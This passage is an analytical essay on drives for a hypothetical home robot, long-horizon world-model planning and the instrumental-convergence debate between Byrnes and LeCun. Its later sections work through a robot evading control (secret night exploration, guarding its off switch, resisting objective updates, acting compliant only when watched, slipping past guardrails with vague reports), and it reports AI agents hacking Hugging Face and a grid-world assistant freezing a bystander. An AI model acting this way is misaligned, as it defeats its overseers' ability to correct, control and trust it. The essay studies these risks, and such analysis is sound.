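*MAGIC* (2026) tries to separate useful influence from other influence. A learned model predicts teammates' futures after the agent's actual action and after an alternative. The agent's influence score depends on the difference between these predictions, and a filter based on the team's task reward then adjusts the score. This makes sense for a team with a shared reward, but the resident and the robot have none on a quiet evening. Writing one would mean specifying what is good for the resident, which is the original problem.

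### Keeping a person's options open

An assistant can also try to increase the person's empowerment instead of its own, as Yuqing Du and colleagues proposed in 2020. The main attraction is that the assistant doesn't have to know what the person wants, because a person who can reach more outcomes can choose among them.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, write the quantity as

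E(s) = I(A; S′ | s)

where A is the person's next H actions and S′ is the state after them. It is the same mutual information as in the robot's own empowerment, but with the person's actions in place of the robot's. It also leaves out the maximum over action probabilities, so the score depends on how the person actually behaves. The robot's policy affects the score too, because a robot can block a doorway or clear it.

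Suppose the resident, on the quiet evening, is equally likely to go to any of four rooms, and equally likely to tell the robot to stay with them or to go away. If the robot ignores these requests, the resident's actions determine only which room they are in, and E is 2 bits. If the robot obeys, the resident also controls whether they have company, and E is 3 bits. So this drive gives the robot a reason to leave when asked. A robot that always went away would get only 2 bits, even if the resident never wanted company.

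The formula has two problems, though. A robot that reliably did the opposite of each request would also earn 3 bits, because mutual information measures how well actions determine outcomes, not whether the person asked for those outcomes. And if the resident is certain to stay on the sofa all evening, E is zero, even if they are free to get up. In principle, the robot could raise the score by making the resident restless. Designers can avoid the second problem by calculating E as if the resident acted at random.

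Yang and colleagues studied how an assistant that helps one person affects others. In their five-by-five grid worlds, the assistant helps a *user* while a *bystander* pursues its own goals, with boxes in the way of both. The table shows how often assistants trained on two objectives left the bystander with less empowerment than it would have had if the assistant had acted at random, as a percentage of layouts.

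| What the assistant can do | Maximise the user's empowerment | Infer the user's goal and help with it |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

These rates count any loss, however small, so they don't show how much bystanders lost. In the bottom row, the assistant that pursued the user's inferred goal repeatedly froze the bystander when it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that the bystander's movements made it harder for the assistant to predict whether the user would reach the goal. The empowerment-maximising assistant had less to gain from freezing the bystander because it already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

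Other harms looked less deliberate. One assistant stopped on the square the bystander was trying to reach. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because the user would never need to go there. A home robot built to help only the resident might treat a visiting sister similarly.

The obvious remedy is to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 106 layouts in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander gained in 52% of them, with no significant change in the rest. However, the user earned less reward. The sum gave both people equal weight, but the theory doesn't determine whether a resident and a guest should be weighted equally.

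### Sympathy and approval

None of these drives responds directly to how a person feels when the robot isn't watching. People do sometimes care about this, and in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) Byrnes offers a hypothesis about how the human brain makes it possible. He is confident about the general background but calls the specific social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best", and he doesn't know which cells would carry out some of the main steps. He still describes the account as a sketch in the title of its May 2026 preprint version.

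Byrnes starts from the problem that genes can't refer to concepts a person learns later. No gene can contain the instruction "feel good if Zoe is happy", because the brain has to learn who Zoe is and what her happiness looks like. He proposes that it gets round this in four steps:

1. Simple inborn detectors in the brainstem respond to faces, voices and ways of walking. They switch on a signal that means, roughly, "I am thinking of another person".
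2. The brain learns which thoughts usually go with that signal. Later, the thought of Zoe can switch it on even when she is somewhere else.
3. For a fraction of a second, the signal draws attention away from the person's own bodily feelings. The brain's model of feelings then settles on whatever fits Zoe. A predictor that learned from the person's own pleasure and displeasure now gives an estimate of hers.
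4. An inborn friend-or-enemy setting determines whether Zoe's pleasure feels good or bad, and the person's level of arousal determines how strongly.

In symbols, which Byrnes doesn't use, the reward is roughly

r = a · f · p

where p is how pleased the other person seems, f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and a is arousal, which is higher when the encounter feels important. If Zoe is a friend and seems to be in pain, f is positive and p is negative, so the reward is negative. If she is an enemy, the same pain is rewarding.

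Byrnes thinks the same circuit also makes people want to be liked. It fires strongly when someone makes eye contact with you, and that person is usually thinking about you at the time, so the brain gradually learns to seek other people's pleasure *at you* in particular. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he calls the reward Approval Reward when the other person is thinking about you and Sympathy Reward when they are thinking about something else. With an enemy, the corresponding rewards come from provoking them and from seeing them suffer.

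Some animal experiments fit the account but don't establish it. Rats will choose a maze path that helps another rat, and will free a trapped rat if they are on friendly terms with it. Byrnes notes that a simpler mechanism could explain this behavior. For instance, a rat might just find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding.

A robot with something like Sympathy Reward would not need to see the resident smile. It could use its world model to predict how the resident would feel with the robot in the room and how they would feel alone, and choose accordingly. But Byrnes argues that sympathy goes wrong in people in several ways, and most of these could affect a robot too:

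- People can relieve their own discomfort by helping someone who is suffering, but also by looking away, or by persuading themselves that the person is fine or doesn't matter.
- They may give others what they would like themselves. A robot with a strong drive for company might assume that a resident alone on the sofa is lonely.
- Sympathy gives people some motive to override what others say they want, for example by slipping an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink.
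- Anyone who can fake distress can take advantage of a sympathetic person.

Byrnes believes that Approval Reward usually stops people from drugging their friends, because they imagine what others would think of them. The two drives therefore seem to partly check each other. But someone who seeks approval also wants credit for helping, and may put more effort into help that others will notice. A designer would have to copy both drives to keep these checks, and would then have to balance them.

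### One evening, six answers

The table compares what each drive would probably make the robot do when the resident wants an evening alone. Sympathy and approval have separate rows because they can lead to different behaviour, even if one circuit produces both in people.

| Drive | What earns reward | Likely behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Company, praise and joy detector | Certain sights and sounds | Stays and flatters |
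| Curiosity | New information about the resident | Stays to watch, or interrupts to see what happens; leaves once the resident is predictable |
| Influence | Changes in what the resident does | Interrupts |
| Human empowerment | The resident's control over what happens | Leaves if asked; otherwise keeps out of the way |
| Sympathy | The resident's predicted feelings | Leaves if it predicts that solitude will feel better; interrupts if it mistakes tiredness for sadness |
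| Approval | What the resident feels about the robot | Leaves if this will please the resident, but may come back to be thanked; flatters if that works better |

Only empowerment and sympathy give the robot a reason to leave that doesn't depend on what the robot gains from the resident. The two can still conflict. If a resident asks to be alone but the robot predicts that the resident will be miserable by nine o'clock, empowerment favours leaving and sympathy favours staying.

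A curious robot would also leave if it had become bored with the resident, and its behaviour that evening might look just like consideration. Suppose the resident then slips in the bathroom and can't get up. The curious robot might come back just to watch, because a fall is something new. A robot with an empowerment drive has a reason to help the resident up, since a person on the floor has few options. A robot with an approval drive has a reason to help if it expects gratitude. A sympathetic robot should help as well, unless it has found a way to avoid thinking about the fall.

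The robot with the detector might stay in the hall if its designers had tripled the weight on pain to make it more caring. In the bathroom it could score 9 for interaction, 10 for company, 1 for joy, 1 for praise and 10 for pain. With equal weights, S would be 11 and the robot would go in. With the tripled weight, S would be −9 in the bathroom and 1 in the hall, so the robot would keep away from the injured resident unless it predicted that it could soon end the pain.

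Being interested in people, affecting them, pleasing them and caring how they fare are therefore separate targets, and a robot can do well on one while failing at the others. The experiments also differed in what they measured: Kim and colleagues measured prediction and attention, Doyle and colleagues counted games and tested world models, Jaques and colleagues counted apples, and Yang and colleagues measured control over a grid. Only Kim and colleagues included people, in a pilot where twelve adults wore eye trackers while watching rolling robots. Like the curious agent, the adults preferred to look at the robots that moved in a lifelike way. Nobody tested whether an agent with a social drive could tell when a person wanted it to go away.

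## Pursuing drives over long horizons

A robot can open a cupboard safely by looking a few seconds ahead, but its drives to recharge and seek company last as long as it runs. In Meta AI's summary of LeCun's design, the agent's goal is to keep its cost low over the long run. The robot may have to recharge this afternoon to have enough charge for the resident tomorrow evening, about a million steps later at ten decisions a second.

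Designers can extend an agent's horizon without having it predict a million steps one by one, which no planner in this literature does. They can discount later rewards less steeply, train a critic to estimate distant costs, or plan on several timescales at once. All three methods depend on predictions, which tend to get less accurate further into the future.

### The effective horizon

If an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step, its discounted total is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). Researchers call this number the *effective horizon*. About 63% of the total weight falls within this many steps and 95% within three times as many, so the horizon isn't a sharp cut-off.

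| γ | Effective horizon | At ten decisions a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 10 seconds |
| 0.997 | 333 steps | 33 seconds |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 steps | 17 minutes |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 steps | 28 hours |

Suppose γ is 0.997, a flat battery carries a penalty of 1,000, and opening a new cupboard gives an immediate reward of 1. While the battery has more than about 3.8 minutes left, the discounted penalty for running out is below 1, so the robot opens the cupboard. If a closed door makes the trip back to the dock five minutes long, the robot turns back too late. A homeostatic drive helps because its penalty rises gradually as the charge falls. But that penalty does not reflect the fact that the resident will go out at six and lock the room containing the dock.

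Setting γ to 0.999999 creates a different problem. If the robot's ordinary discomfort is 1 per step, the discounted total is about a million. A 0.1% error in the critic's estimate is then 1,000, which is enough to hide the effect of the flat battery completely. Such a long horizon would also give the robot more reason to protect its future charge from interference.

The robot could make fewer decisions instead. If each decision covers an hour, γ = 0.96 gives a horizon of 25 hours. A lower-level controller then has to move the arm during that hour, so long horizons usually lead to some form of hierarchy.

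Dreamer 4's task of collecting a diamond in Minecraft extends far beyond the agent's effective horizon. The game runs at 20 frames a second, so a γ of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of 17 seconds. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to collect a diamond. A reward that far away would have a weight of about 5 × 10⁻³². Hafner and colleagues therefore trained the agent on 20 smaller tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a stone pickaxe. During the test, the agent followed a fixed sequence of task prompts, so people supplied the long-range plan. Even so, it got a diamond in only 0.7% of hour-long episodes.

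### A critic trained on old novelty

The simple training rule in LeCun's 2022 paper has the critic predict the intrinsic cost a fixed number of steps, δ, after a stored state. If δ corresponds to an hour, the critic learns nothing about a motor that overheats ten minutes from now and cools down again. LeCun mentions predicting a discounted sum of future costs as a more complex option. The usual way to train such a critic is to move its estimate towards

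IC(sₜ₊₁) + γ·TC(sₜ₊₁)

The second term is the critic's own estimate for the next state. The critic therefore learns to predict a distant cost first from the state just before the battery runs out, then from earlier states as training continues. Dreamer 4's critic learns from rewards in a similar way, and speeds up the process by mixing in rewards from later in the imagined trajectory.

Training records of novelty rewards go out of date, while those for hunger stay valid because a charge of 20% carries the same penalty today as it did last month. Suppose the novelty reward for opening a cupboard is 1/√N on the Nth opening, and the memory holds one record of each opening. After 100 openings, the average recorded reward is 0.19, but the reward for the next opening will be only 0.10. A critic that learns equally from all the records will predict nearly twice the reward the robot will get, and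 the ratio approaches two as the number of openings grows.

The error also spreads to the hall in front of the cupboard, because the hall used to lead to something new. After a month, the critic's estimates could be roughly accurate for hunger but overestimate the novelty of familiar places. The robot would then explore more than its designers intended, even though nobody had changed the weights on its drives.

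LeCun's memory stores each state with the cost recorded at the time. The simplest fix is to store the experience without that cost and let the current drive score it again during training. Keller and colleagues do something close to this, since their drive module scores newly imagined trajectories with its latest predictors. The critic still adjusts gradually, so it can lag behind a drive that changes quickly. Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested another fix, adding visit counts to the state, which would also let the critic learn that the tenth opening is worth less than the first.

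### Subgoals and the reasons for them

In the Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) explains hierarchical planning with the example of a trip from an office at New York University to Paris. The top level plans to reduce the distance to Paris and predicts that being at the airport would help. The level below therefore plans to reduce the distance to the airport, by going down to the street and taking a taxi. Higher levels predict further ahead in less detail, so the top level can plan without predicting whether the taxi will meet traffic.

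In the 2022 paper, a high-level "action" is a condition that the lower level's predicted states should meet, and a cost module measures how well they meet it. LeCun calls this procedure "top down and greedy" and suggests that optimising all levels together would be better.

A robot can meet a subgoal without serving the drive behind it. When the home robot's battery is low, its top level might choose "at the dock" as a subgoal, and the lower level would then minimise the distance to the dock. If the resident has unplugged the dock to use the vacuum cleaner, the robot can reach the dock and gain no charge. With a drive for company, the subgoal might be "next to the resident", which the robot could achieve by following the resident into the bathroom. The top level can correct such mistakes when it replans, but only if its latent state still contains the relevant facts.

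In a hierarchy of world models, the lower level's cost may not include the agent's drives. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, trains a hierarchy in which each level has its own latent space. JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, is LeCun's name for a model that predicts latent states instead of pixels. The lower level's cost is just the squared distance between its predicted states and the subgoals from the level above, so it has no term for any drive.

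Zhang and colleagues then checked what information each level had kept. For a simulated four-legged ant in a maze, the ant's position remained easy to recover from the higher levels, but the pose of its legs became harder to recover because legs move too quickly to predict over long periods. Losing that detail is useful for finding a way through a maze, but a resident's expression also changes much faster than their location. A high level might therefore keep the information that a resident is on the sofa but lose the information that they are frowning. The effect was strong only where some features changed much faster than others, and the researchers saw little of it in manipulation tasks.

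LeCun's slides repeat the guardrail objectives at every level of the hierarchy. Designers could repeat the drives too, so that the lower level would detect when the agent's battery isn't charging at the dock. They would then have to balance each drive against the subgoal at every level.

Subgoals can also be unreachable. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, a 2026 paper from Meta and several universities, describes a planner called HWM whose top level predicts how the world will change under compressed sequences of actions. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests HWM on pulling open a drawer blocked by a cup. HWM pulled the drawer against the cup and succeeded in only 4 of 20 trials. The paper also introduces RS-JEPA, whose top level predicts where its lower-level planner would end up if it pursued each subgoal.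 RS-JEPA moved the cup first and succeeded in 12 of 20 trials.

RS-JEPA's predictor learns from the robot's actual attempts. When He and colleagues trained it on imagined outcomes instead, success on LIBERO-Long, a set of simulated multi-step tasks, fell from 50.7% to 31.3%. They also gave old attempts less weight, because these understate what the lower level can reach after it has improved. But the predictor estimates only whether the robot can reach a subgoal, not whether getting there will be useful, so it could rate a charging dock as easy to reach even if the dock is unplugged.

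### Errors in imagined futures

In the 2024 lecture, LeCun argued that language models are "doomed" because their errors compound. If each new token (a word or part of one) has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Language models now write long programs and proofs that pass checks, so the argument was too pessimistic about them. The formula also applies to LeCun's proposal, because a world model feeds each prediction into the next.

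If each predicted step has an independent 0.99 probability of staying usable, the probability that a whole trajectory stays usable is 0.37 for 100 steps, or ten seconds for the home robot, and 0.007 for 500 steps. To have an even chance of staying usable for a whole day of 864,000 steps, the model would have to fail less than once in a million steps.

Independence is a crude assumption, though, and real trajectories can do better or worse:

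- Errors cluster. Suppose half of the robot's trajectories stay in the hall, where the model never fails, and the other half involve hinged doors, where it fails on 2% of steps. The average failure rate at the start is still 1%, but 57% of trajectories survive 100 steps and 50% survive 500.
- Some errors disappear. If the robot drives into a corner, it ends up in the corner even if the model was slightly wrong about its route.
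- Search favours errors. A planner picks the plan with the best predicted result, which is often one that the model has overrated. He and colleagues put this bias at up to σ√(2 ln N), where σ is the size of the random prediction errors and N is the number of candidates. With 1,000 candidates, that is 3.7σ.

A curiosity drive could make the search problem worse. It favours plans that lead to places where the world model is uncertain, so the failure rate for the plans the robot chooses would probably be higher than the average in familiar places.

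*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) directly measures compounding error on robot recordings. To predict two seconds ahead, the low-level model needed up to 16 steps, each starting from the previous prediction, while the high-level model needed one. The low-level model was more accurate up to one second ahead, but the high-level model was more accurate from about 1.5 seconds onwards.

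Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4's world model on histories with added noise, so that small errors in earlier predictions would affect later ones less. A person playing inside the model completed 14 of 16 short tasks, such as building a wall. But the model uses only the last 9.6 seconds of history, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed over time. A home robot with the same limit could wrongly predict that the mugs in a cupboard had changed soon after it closed the door.

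Replanning from fresh observations prevents many of these errors from building up. If the robot observes its surroundings every ten steps, each stretch of its plan remains valid with a probability of 0.90, and a bad prediction usually causes about a second of misguided movement. But replanning can't undo damage such as a broken glass. It also doesn't extend how far ahead the robot plans. If neither the plan nor the critic's estimate accounts for the battery going flat tonight, more frequent observations won't fix the omission.

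Replanning also takes time. V-JEPA 2-AC, the planner in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), uses a world model trained first on video and then on robot recordings. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, reports that this planner needs about 16 seconds per action, which would limit a robot to about 5,400 actions a day. The same planner took about 1.6 seconds per decision in He and colleagues' tests, so its speed depends heavily on the set-up. RS-JEPA took 0.12 seconds in those tests.

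### More practice in a fixed model

A robot could also spend the night training its policy inside its world model, but too much of this training may make it less adaptable. In Keller and colleagues' Craftax experiments, agents that trained longer in a frozen world model had better initial control but adapted less well to the real game.

The results are averages over the seven best drives, so they probably don't come from a quirk of one reward. However, the policies with the most updates had also trained alongside the world model during exploration, so the number of updates may not be the only reason their results differed.

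Progress in Craftax depends on a chain of achievements, since an agent needs some tools to make others. Keller and colleagues suggest that the world model may represent the later steps poorly. A robot that trains every night in a model of its kitchen might have a similar problem when the kitchen is rearranged. Designers could limit the number of updates between batches of real experience, though the right limit would depend on the task.

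### How far planners reach

In *V-JEPA 2*, researchers had a real robot arm pick up an object and put it down elsewhere. They gave the planner images of two intermediate subgoals and the final goal, and it worked toward each in turn for 4, 10 and 4 time steps. When *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* tested V-JEPA 2-AC with only the final image, it never succeeded. To place a cup, the arm first has to make movements that increase the distance to the goal image, so a planner that only tries to reduce this distance gets stuck.

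He and colleagues point out that a perfect world model wouldn't solve this. A planner stalls wherever nothing within its horizon looks closer to the goal. Hierarchy helps by supplying nearer goals, as these success rates show:

| Test | One level | Several levels | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block to a goal 25 steps away | 84% | 89% | *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* |
| Push a block to a goal 50 steps away | 55% | 78% | *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* |
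| Push a block to a goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% | *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* |
| Move a cup with a real arm | 0% | 70% | *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* |
| Guide a simulated ant through a maze | 18% | 73% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Complete LIBERO-Long tasks | 11.6% | 50.7% | He and colleagues |

The result in the last row depends on practice as well as hierarchy. RS-JEPA practised for about 10,000 episodes per set of tasks, and before that it succeeded only 11.5% of the time. The planners it competed with had the same practice budget, however, and the best of them reached 37.2%.

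Better representations help too. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which represents the scene as a set of objects, reached 86.1% on robot-arm tasks, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1. However, each attempt lasted at most 100 planning steps. In *RoboJEPA* (2026), success on a real robot rose with model size and generally fell as tasks became more complex.

"Long-horizon" has a modest meaning in this work. *PILOT* (2026) uses it for tasks that take more than one basic movement and extend beyond what a single planning call predicts. PILOT averaged 68.8% on four real manipulation tasks. RS-JEPA reached goals up to 179 steps away at least half the time, compared with 32 steps for V-JEPA 2-AC, but 179 steps is only about 18 seconds for a robot that makes ten decisions a second.

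Each extra level in RS-JEPA multiplied this distance by about 1.9. At that rate, the planner would need another 13 or 14 levels to cover a day, but He and colleagues found that growth slowed at higher levels. Usable training data may run out before then. Zhang and colleagues' three-level planner did badly at pushing a block, probably because the recordings were too short, and a fourth level left only 14% of the training transitions usable. A level that predicts in hours would need recordings many hours long.

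These planners also had easier objectives than drives. Researchers gave them a goal image or an instruction, and they only had to reach the goal once. Hunger returns every day, and a cupboard loses its novelty while the robot is still planning how to explore it. Designers would have no goal image to supply for the drive for company, because the same picture of the resident on the sofa could show a good evening or a bad one.

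## When a drive gives reasons to resist control

A planner that predicts only 18 seconds ahead can't foresee that the resident might switch it off next week. A robot with a much longer horizon could, and its best-scoring plans might then include keeping the resident away from the switch, even though nobody gave it a drive to seek power.

### The instrumental argument

AI safety researchers call this pattern *instrumental convergence*. Agents with very different goals can all benefit from the same means, such as staying switched on, gathering resources and keeping their goals unchanged. Byrnes applies the idea to LeCun's architecture in his 2023 critique, *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

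1. The agent has a drive, and it prefers plans that satisfy the drive in future.
2. Its world model predicts that people might get in the way.
3. Some action open to the agent would make this less likely.
4. By the agent's own scoring, the action gains more than it costs.

An agent that picks the plan with the best score will resist control if that plan includes resisting. It doesn't need to seek dominance, feel anger or fear death to do so.

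Byrnes argues that three of LeCun's drives could give an AI reasons to seek control. If an AI wants to avoid hunger and expects that people might not recharge it, it could sweet-talk them or, better still, get into a position where it can recharge without asking. An AI that wants to avoid pain has a similar reason if people might hurt it or fail to help it, as does a curious AI if people might not offer it enough novelty. The home robot might hide the vacuum cleaner that competes for its socket, keep its arm away from a technician, or open cupboards while the resident sleeps.

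Leaving these drives out may not stop an AI from resisting control. Byrnes argues that an AI may need curiosity to work at all, and that a useful goal, such as designing a better solar cell, gives an agent the same reasons to resist. Treating AIs well may not be enough either. People feel hunger, pain and curiosity and still make good colleagues, but they also have other motives, including kindness, friendship and respect for norms. Byrnes compares an AI without these motives to a sociopath, who may return kindness only while it benefits them.

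### What asking permission costs

Suppose exploring the flat is worth 1 unit a day to a newly installed robot, for 100 days. If the robot asks for permission, there is a 20% chance that the resident will stop it at once and for good. Asking therefore has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 = 80. Exploring secretly at night is worth 100, so the robot gains 20 by evading control.

A robot that has lived in the flat for years might have only 5 left to gain from novelty. Asking is worth 4 and evading is worth 5, a difference of 1.

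More generally, the robot evades when

p · V > c

where p is the chance that the resident stops it, V is everything the drive still has to gain, and c is the penalty for evading. A penalty of 10 deters the long-installed robot but not the new one, which would need a penalty above 20. The same penalty can therefore work in one home and fail in another.

The result is sensitive to the other assumptions. This table changes one at a time for the new robot:

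| Assumption | Gain from evading | Expected penalty | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 20 | 10 | Evades |
| The resident stops only 2% of requests | 2 | 10 | Asks |
| Each day's reward counts 10% less than the previous day's | 2 | 10 | Asks |
| Evasion fails 15% of the time, and the resident then stops the robot at once | 5 | 10 | Asks |
| The penalty applies only if the resident notices, which happens 25% of the time | 20 | 2.5 | Evades |
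| The front door is open, so the novelty lasts 1,000 days | 200 | 10 | Evades |

Treating the robot well reduces its incentive to resist control, because a robot that rarely expects a refusal gains little by avoiding one. A short horizon reduces that incentive even more. At Dreamer 4's discount factor and ten decisions a second, novelty that the robot might lose tomorrow has almost no weight in its decisions today. But the same discounting would make the robot bad at planning for tomorrow, so designers who want long-term competence give up this protection.

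V also depends on the type of curiosity. A reward for learning progress runs out once the robot has learned to predict everything it can in the flat, so V shrinks over time. A novelty reward that returns every episode, as in Never Give Up, keeps V high for as long as the robot runs.

How hunger affects a robot's response to its off switch depends largely on what the robot expects after shutdown. LeCun treats hunger as a cost whose lowest possible value is zero. If the cost module assigns zero to every state after shutdown, being off has the lowest possible cost, and the robot has a reason to press the switch itself. If the module keeps assigning a cost to the slowly draining battery, the robot has a reason to guard the switch. A battery set point doesn't rule out resistance either, since a robot can go to great lengths to protect a modest charge.

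### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked whether such incentives are typical or appear only in chosen examples. They defined an agent's power in a state as, roughly, the reward per step it could obtain from there by acting optimally, averaged over many possible reward functions.

Suppose the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1. A robot that is permanently off gets only one such number, which averages 1/2. A robot that can stay where it is or move permanently to the next room can choose the better of two numbers, which averages 2/3, so it has more power. Unlike empowerment, which depends on how many outcomes the agent could tell apart, this measure of power depends on which goals the agent could achieve.

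Turner and colleagues then defined "most reward functions". They take any reward function and reassign its rewards among the states in every possible way. An option counts as better for most reward functions if it is better in at least as many of these rearrangements as it is worse in, whichever reward function they started from.

For example, suppose a robot can end up switched off, or settle in the kitchen, the hall or the living room. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these outcomes, and being off gets the highest reward in 6 of them. In the other 18, a robot that maximises its long-run average reward avoids being switched off. With a thousand possible outcomes, it would avoid being switched off in 99.9% of the assignments.

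The theorem covers cases where one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, as the three rooms contain a copy of the single outcome "off". Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising average reward tend to avoid shutdown in many environments that represent shutdown as a state the agent cannot leave.

The proofs cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. None of these conditions holds for a real robot. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent maximises average reward, which gives the distant future as much weight as the present. Turner and colleagues prove another result that holds at any discount factor, but it requires symmetries that few environments have. They expect their main conclusions to generalise but have not proved it.

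*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a follow-up by Turner, removes the restriction to optimal policies and finite environments. It covers decision-makers that are *retargetable*, meaning that changing their parameters can redirect them from one outcome to another. These include any agent that chooses by the expected utility of outcomes. The conclusion still concerns most parameter settings, and it may not hold for the ones designers choose, since they don't choose at random.

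Turner and colleagues acknowledge this about reward functions, but answer that designers who try to specify a good one may still find it hard to avoid a bad incentive. They do not claim that power-seeking always harms people, since they had no formal account of when it takes power from other agents. Some power-seeking is welcome. For example, the same reasoning implies that an optimal robot would tend not to break a vase, because breaking it removes options.

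The theorems apply poorly to curiosity. A novelty bonus is a fixed function only if the state includes visit counts, and because those counts can grow for ever, the number of states is then infinite. A bonus of β/√N also fades towards zero, so in the long run a robot that has explored everything earns the same average reward as one that is off. The sum with p and V is a better guide here because it deals with the particular drive and flat.

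### LeCun's reply

In their 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. Intelligence helps an agent reach its goals but doesn't give it any. Animals want to survive because they evolved to, and machines didn't evolve. Even among intelligent animals, the drive to dominate is far from universal. Orangutans live largely alone, and the females don't seek dominance.

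On this view, an AI's goals come from its designers, who can also build in limits. In a 2025 LinkedIn post, LeCun proposed hardwiring AI systems so they can act only to complete objectives people give them, subject to guardrails. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, he considers empathy and submission to humans essential and also wants many simpler rules. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* gives one of his examples, a rule against swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

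LeCun doesn't expect designers to get all this right the first time. In a 2019 online debate with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, he compared an objective without safeguards to a car without brakes, and asked why anyone would be stupid enough to build one. If the safeguards proved incomplete, he said, people would add new terms to the objective. He thought this would be easier than correcting people or companies, because engineers can modify a machine's objective directly.

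LeCun took a similar position in 2026. In an interview with Fortune, he said he had "zero concerns" about recent incidents in which AI agents went rogue, including one in July when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quotes him as saying that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their sandboxes, the environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents "totally preventable".

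In Seoul on 12 October 2026, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and said that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He sees no way for a system to suddenly become powerful enough to rule people, because AI advances gradually and in many separate fields. In his conversation with Manyika, he compared future AI systems to research assistants who may be cleverer than their boss but still work on what the boss chooses.

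LeCun's case is therefore mainly about engineering. He expects early robots to be too weak to do much harm, so designers will be able to find their faults, correct the objective, tighten the limits and test again before they build anything stronger. Aviation became safe in much this way, without anyone first proving that an aircraft could never crash.

### Foresight, opportunity and opposing motives

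LeCun and Zador are right that intelligence doesn't produce a wish to dominate, but Byrnes doesn't assume that it does. The night-time explorer gains its 20 from curiosity alone. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, made a similar point in September 2026, warning that AI "may derive subgoals" that give it a reason to remove people, even if nobody misuses it (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

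In a small experimental example from Yang and colleagues' grid worlds, an assistant with no drive to dominate anyone froze a bystander. This was interference with a person rather than resistance to control, because the bystander never tried to switch the assistant off.

The rogue agents in the Fortune interview can support either side. If LeCun is right that they did what people asked, they broke into another company's systems without any wish for power, as the instrumental argument predicts. If he is also right about the sandboxes, better ones would have removed the opportunity. The agents were working on assigned tasks, so the case provides no direct evidence about curiosity or hunger.

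In the 2019 debate, LeCun also argued that instrumental subgoals are much weaker than hardwired objectives. The calculation partly supports him. The gain from evasion is p · V, which cannot exceed V, the value of the drive it serves. A hardwired penalty of 21 would be enough to make the new robot ask for permission.

But the penalty works only if the cost module detects evasion. A robot can explore at night, close a door behind it, or give a vague answer about what it did that morning. A guardrail trained on pictures of robots blocking an off switch might score all of these as harmless. Learned scores for joy and praise have a similar weakness, as Byrnes argues about LeCun's social drives. The planner makes the problem worse because it favours whichever form of evasion the guardrail fails to penalise.

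Testing can miss the problem too. With a penalty of 10, the new robot gains from evasion only if it expects to succeed more than 90% of the time. It might expect 85% in a laboratory full of cameras and ask for permission in every test, then expect 99% in a flat with no cameras and evade, even though its drives haven't changed. The comparison with jets fails here, because an aircraft doesn't predict whether an inspector is watching and change its behaviour to suit. Designers would need tests in which the robot believes evasion would succeed.

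LeCun's plan to correct faulty objectives has a similar problem. In his 2022 paper, the intrinsic cost can't be modified from outside, whereas in 2019 he relied on people being able to change it. These positions are compatible if only the manufacturer can install a new cost module. But the robot would judge that update by its current drives. If the update removes curiosity, a robot with 100 still to gain from curiosity expects to lose all of it, so it has more reason to avoid the update than to avoid asking for permission.

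The argument is much weaker for the robots that researchers can build now. Their world models predict only seconds ahead and don't represent a resident's decision to call the manufacturer. A robot that can't foresee that decision has no reason to prevent it. LeCun's gradualism is plausible here, since a clumsy robot will probably fail at evasion before it succeeds, and its owner can report the failed attempts. This depends on designers finding and fixing faults faster than the robots' foresight improves, and neither LeCun nor Byrnes measures either rate.

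They also disagree about what to do in the meantime. LeCun would keep building and correct the objective along the way. Byrnes compares the project to bioengineering a new intelligent species without knowing whether it will care about people. He writes that researchers in that position should halt all other work on the programme until they have an answer.

### Curious agents in theory

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, define a curious agent with unlimited computing power whose only objective is expected information gain. It starts with a probability for every environment that a computer could simulate, and chooses the actions it expects to change these probabilities the most. They prove that the agent doesn't treat noise as information, so it would not keep watching a television showing static.

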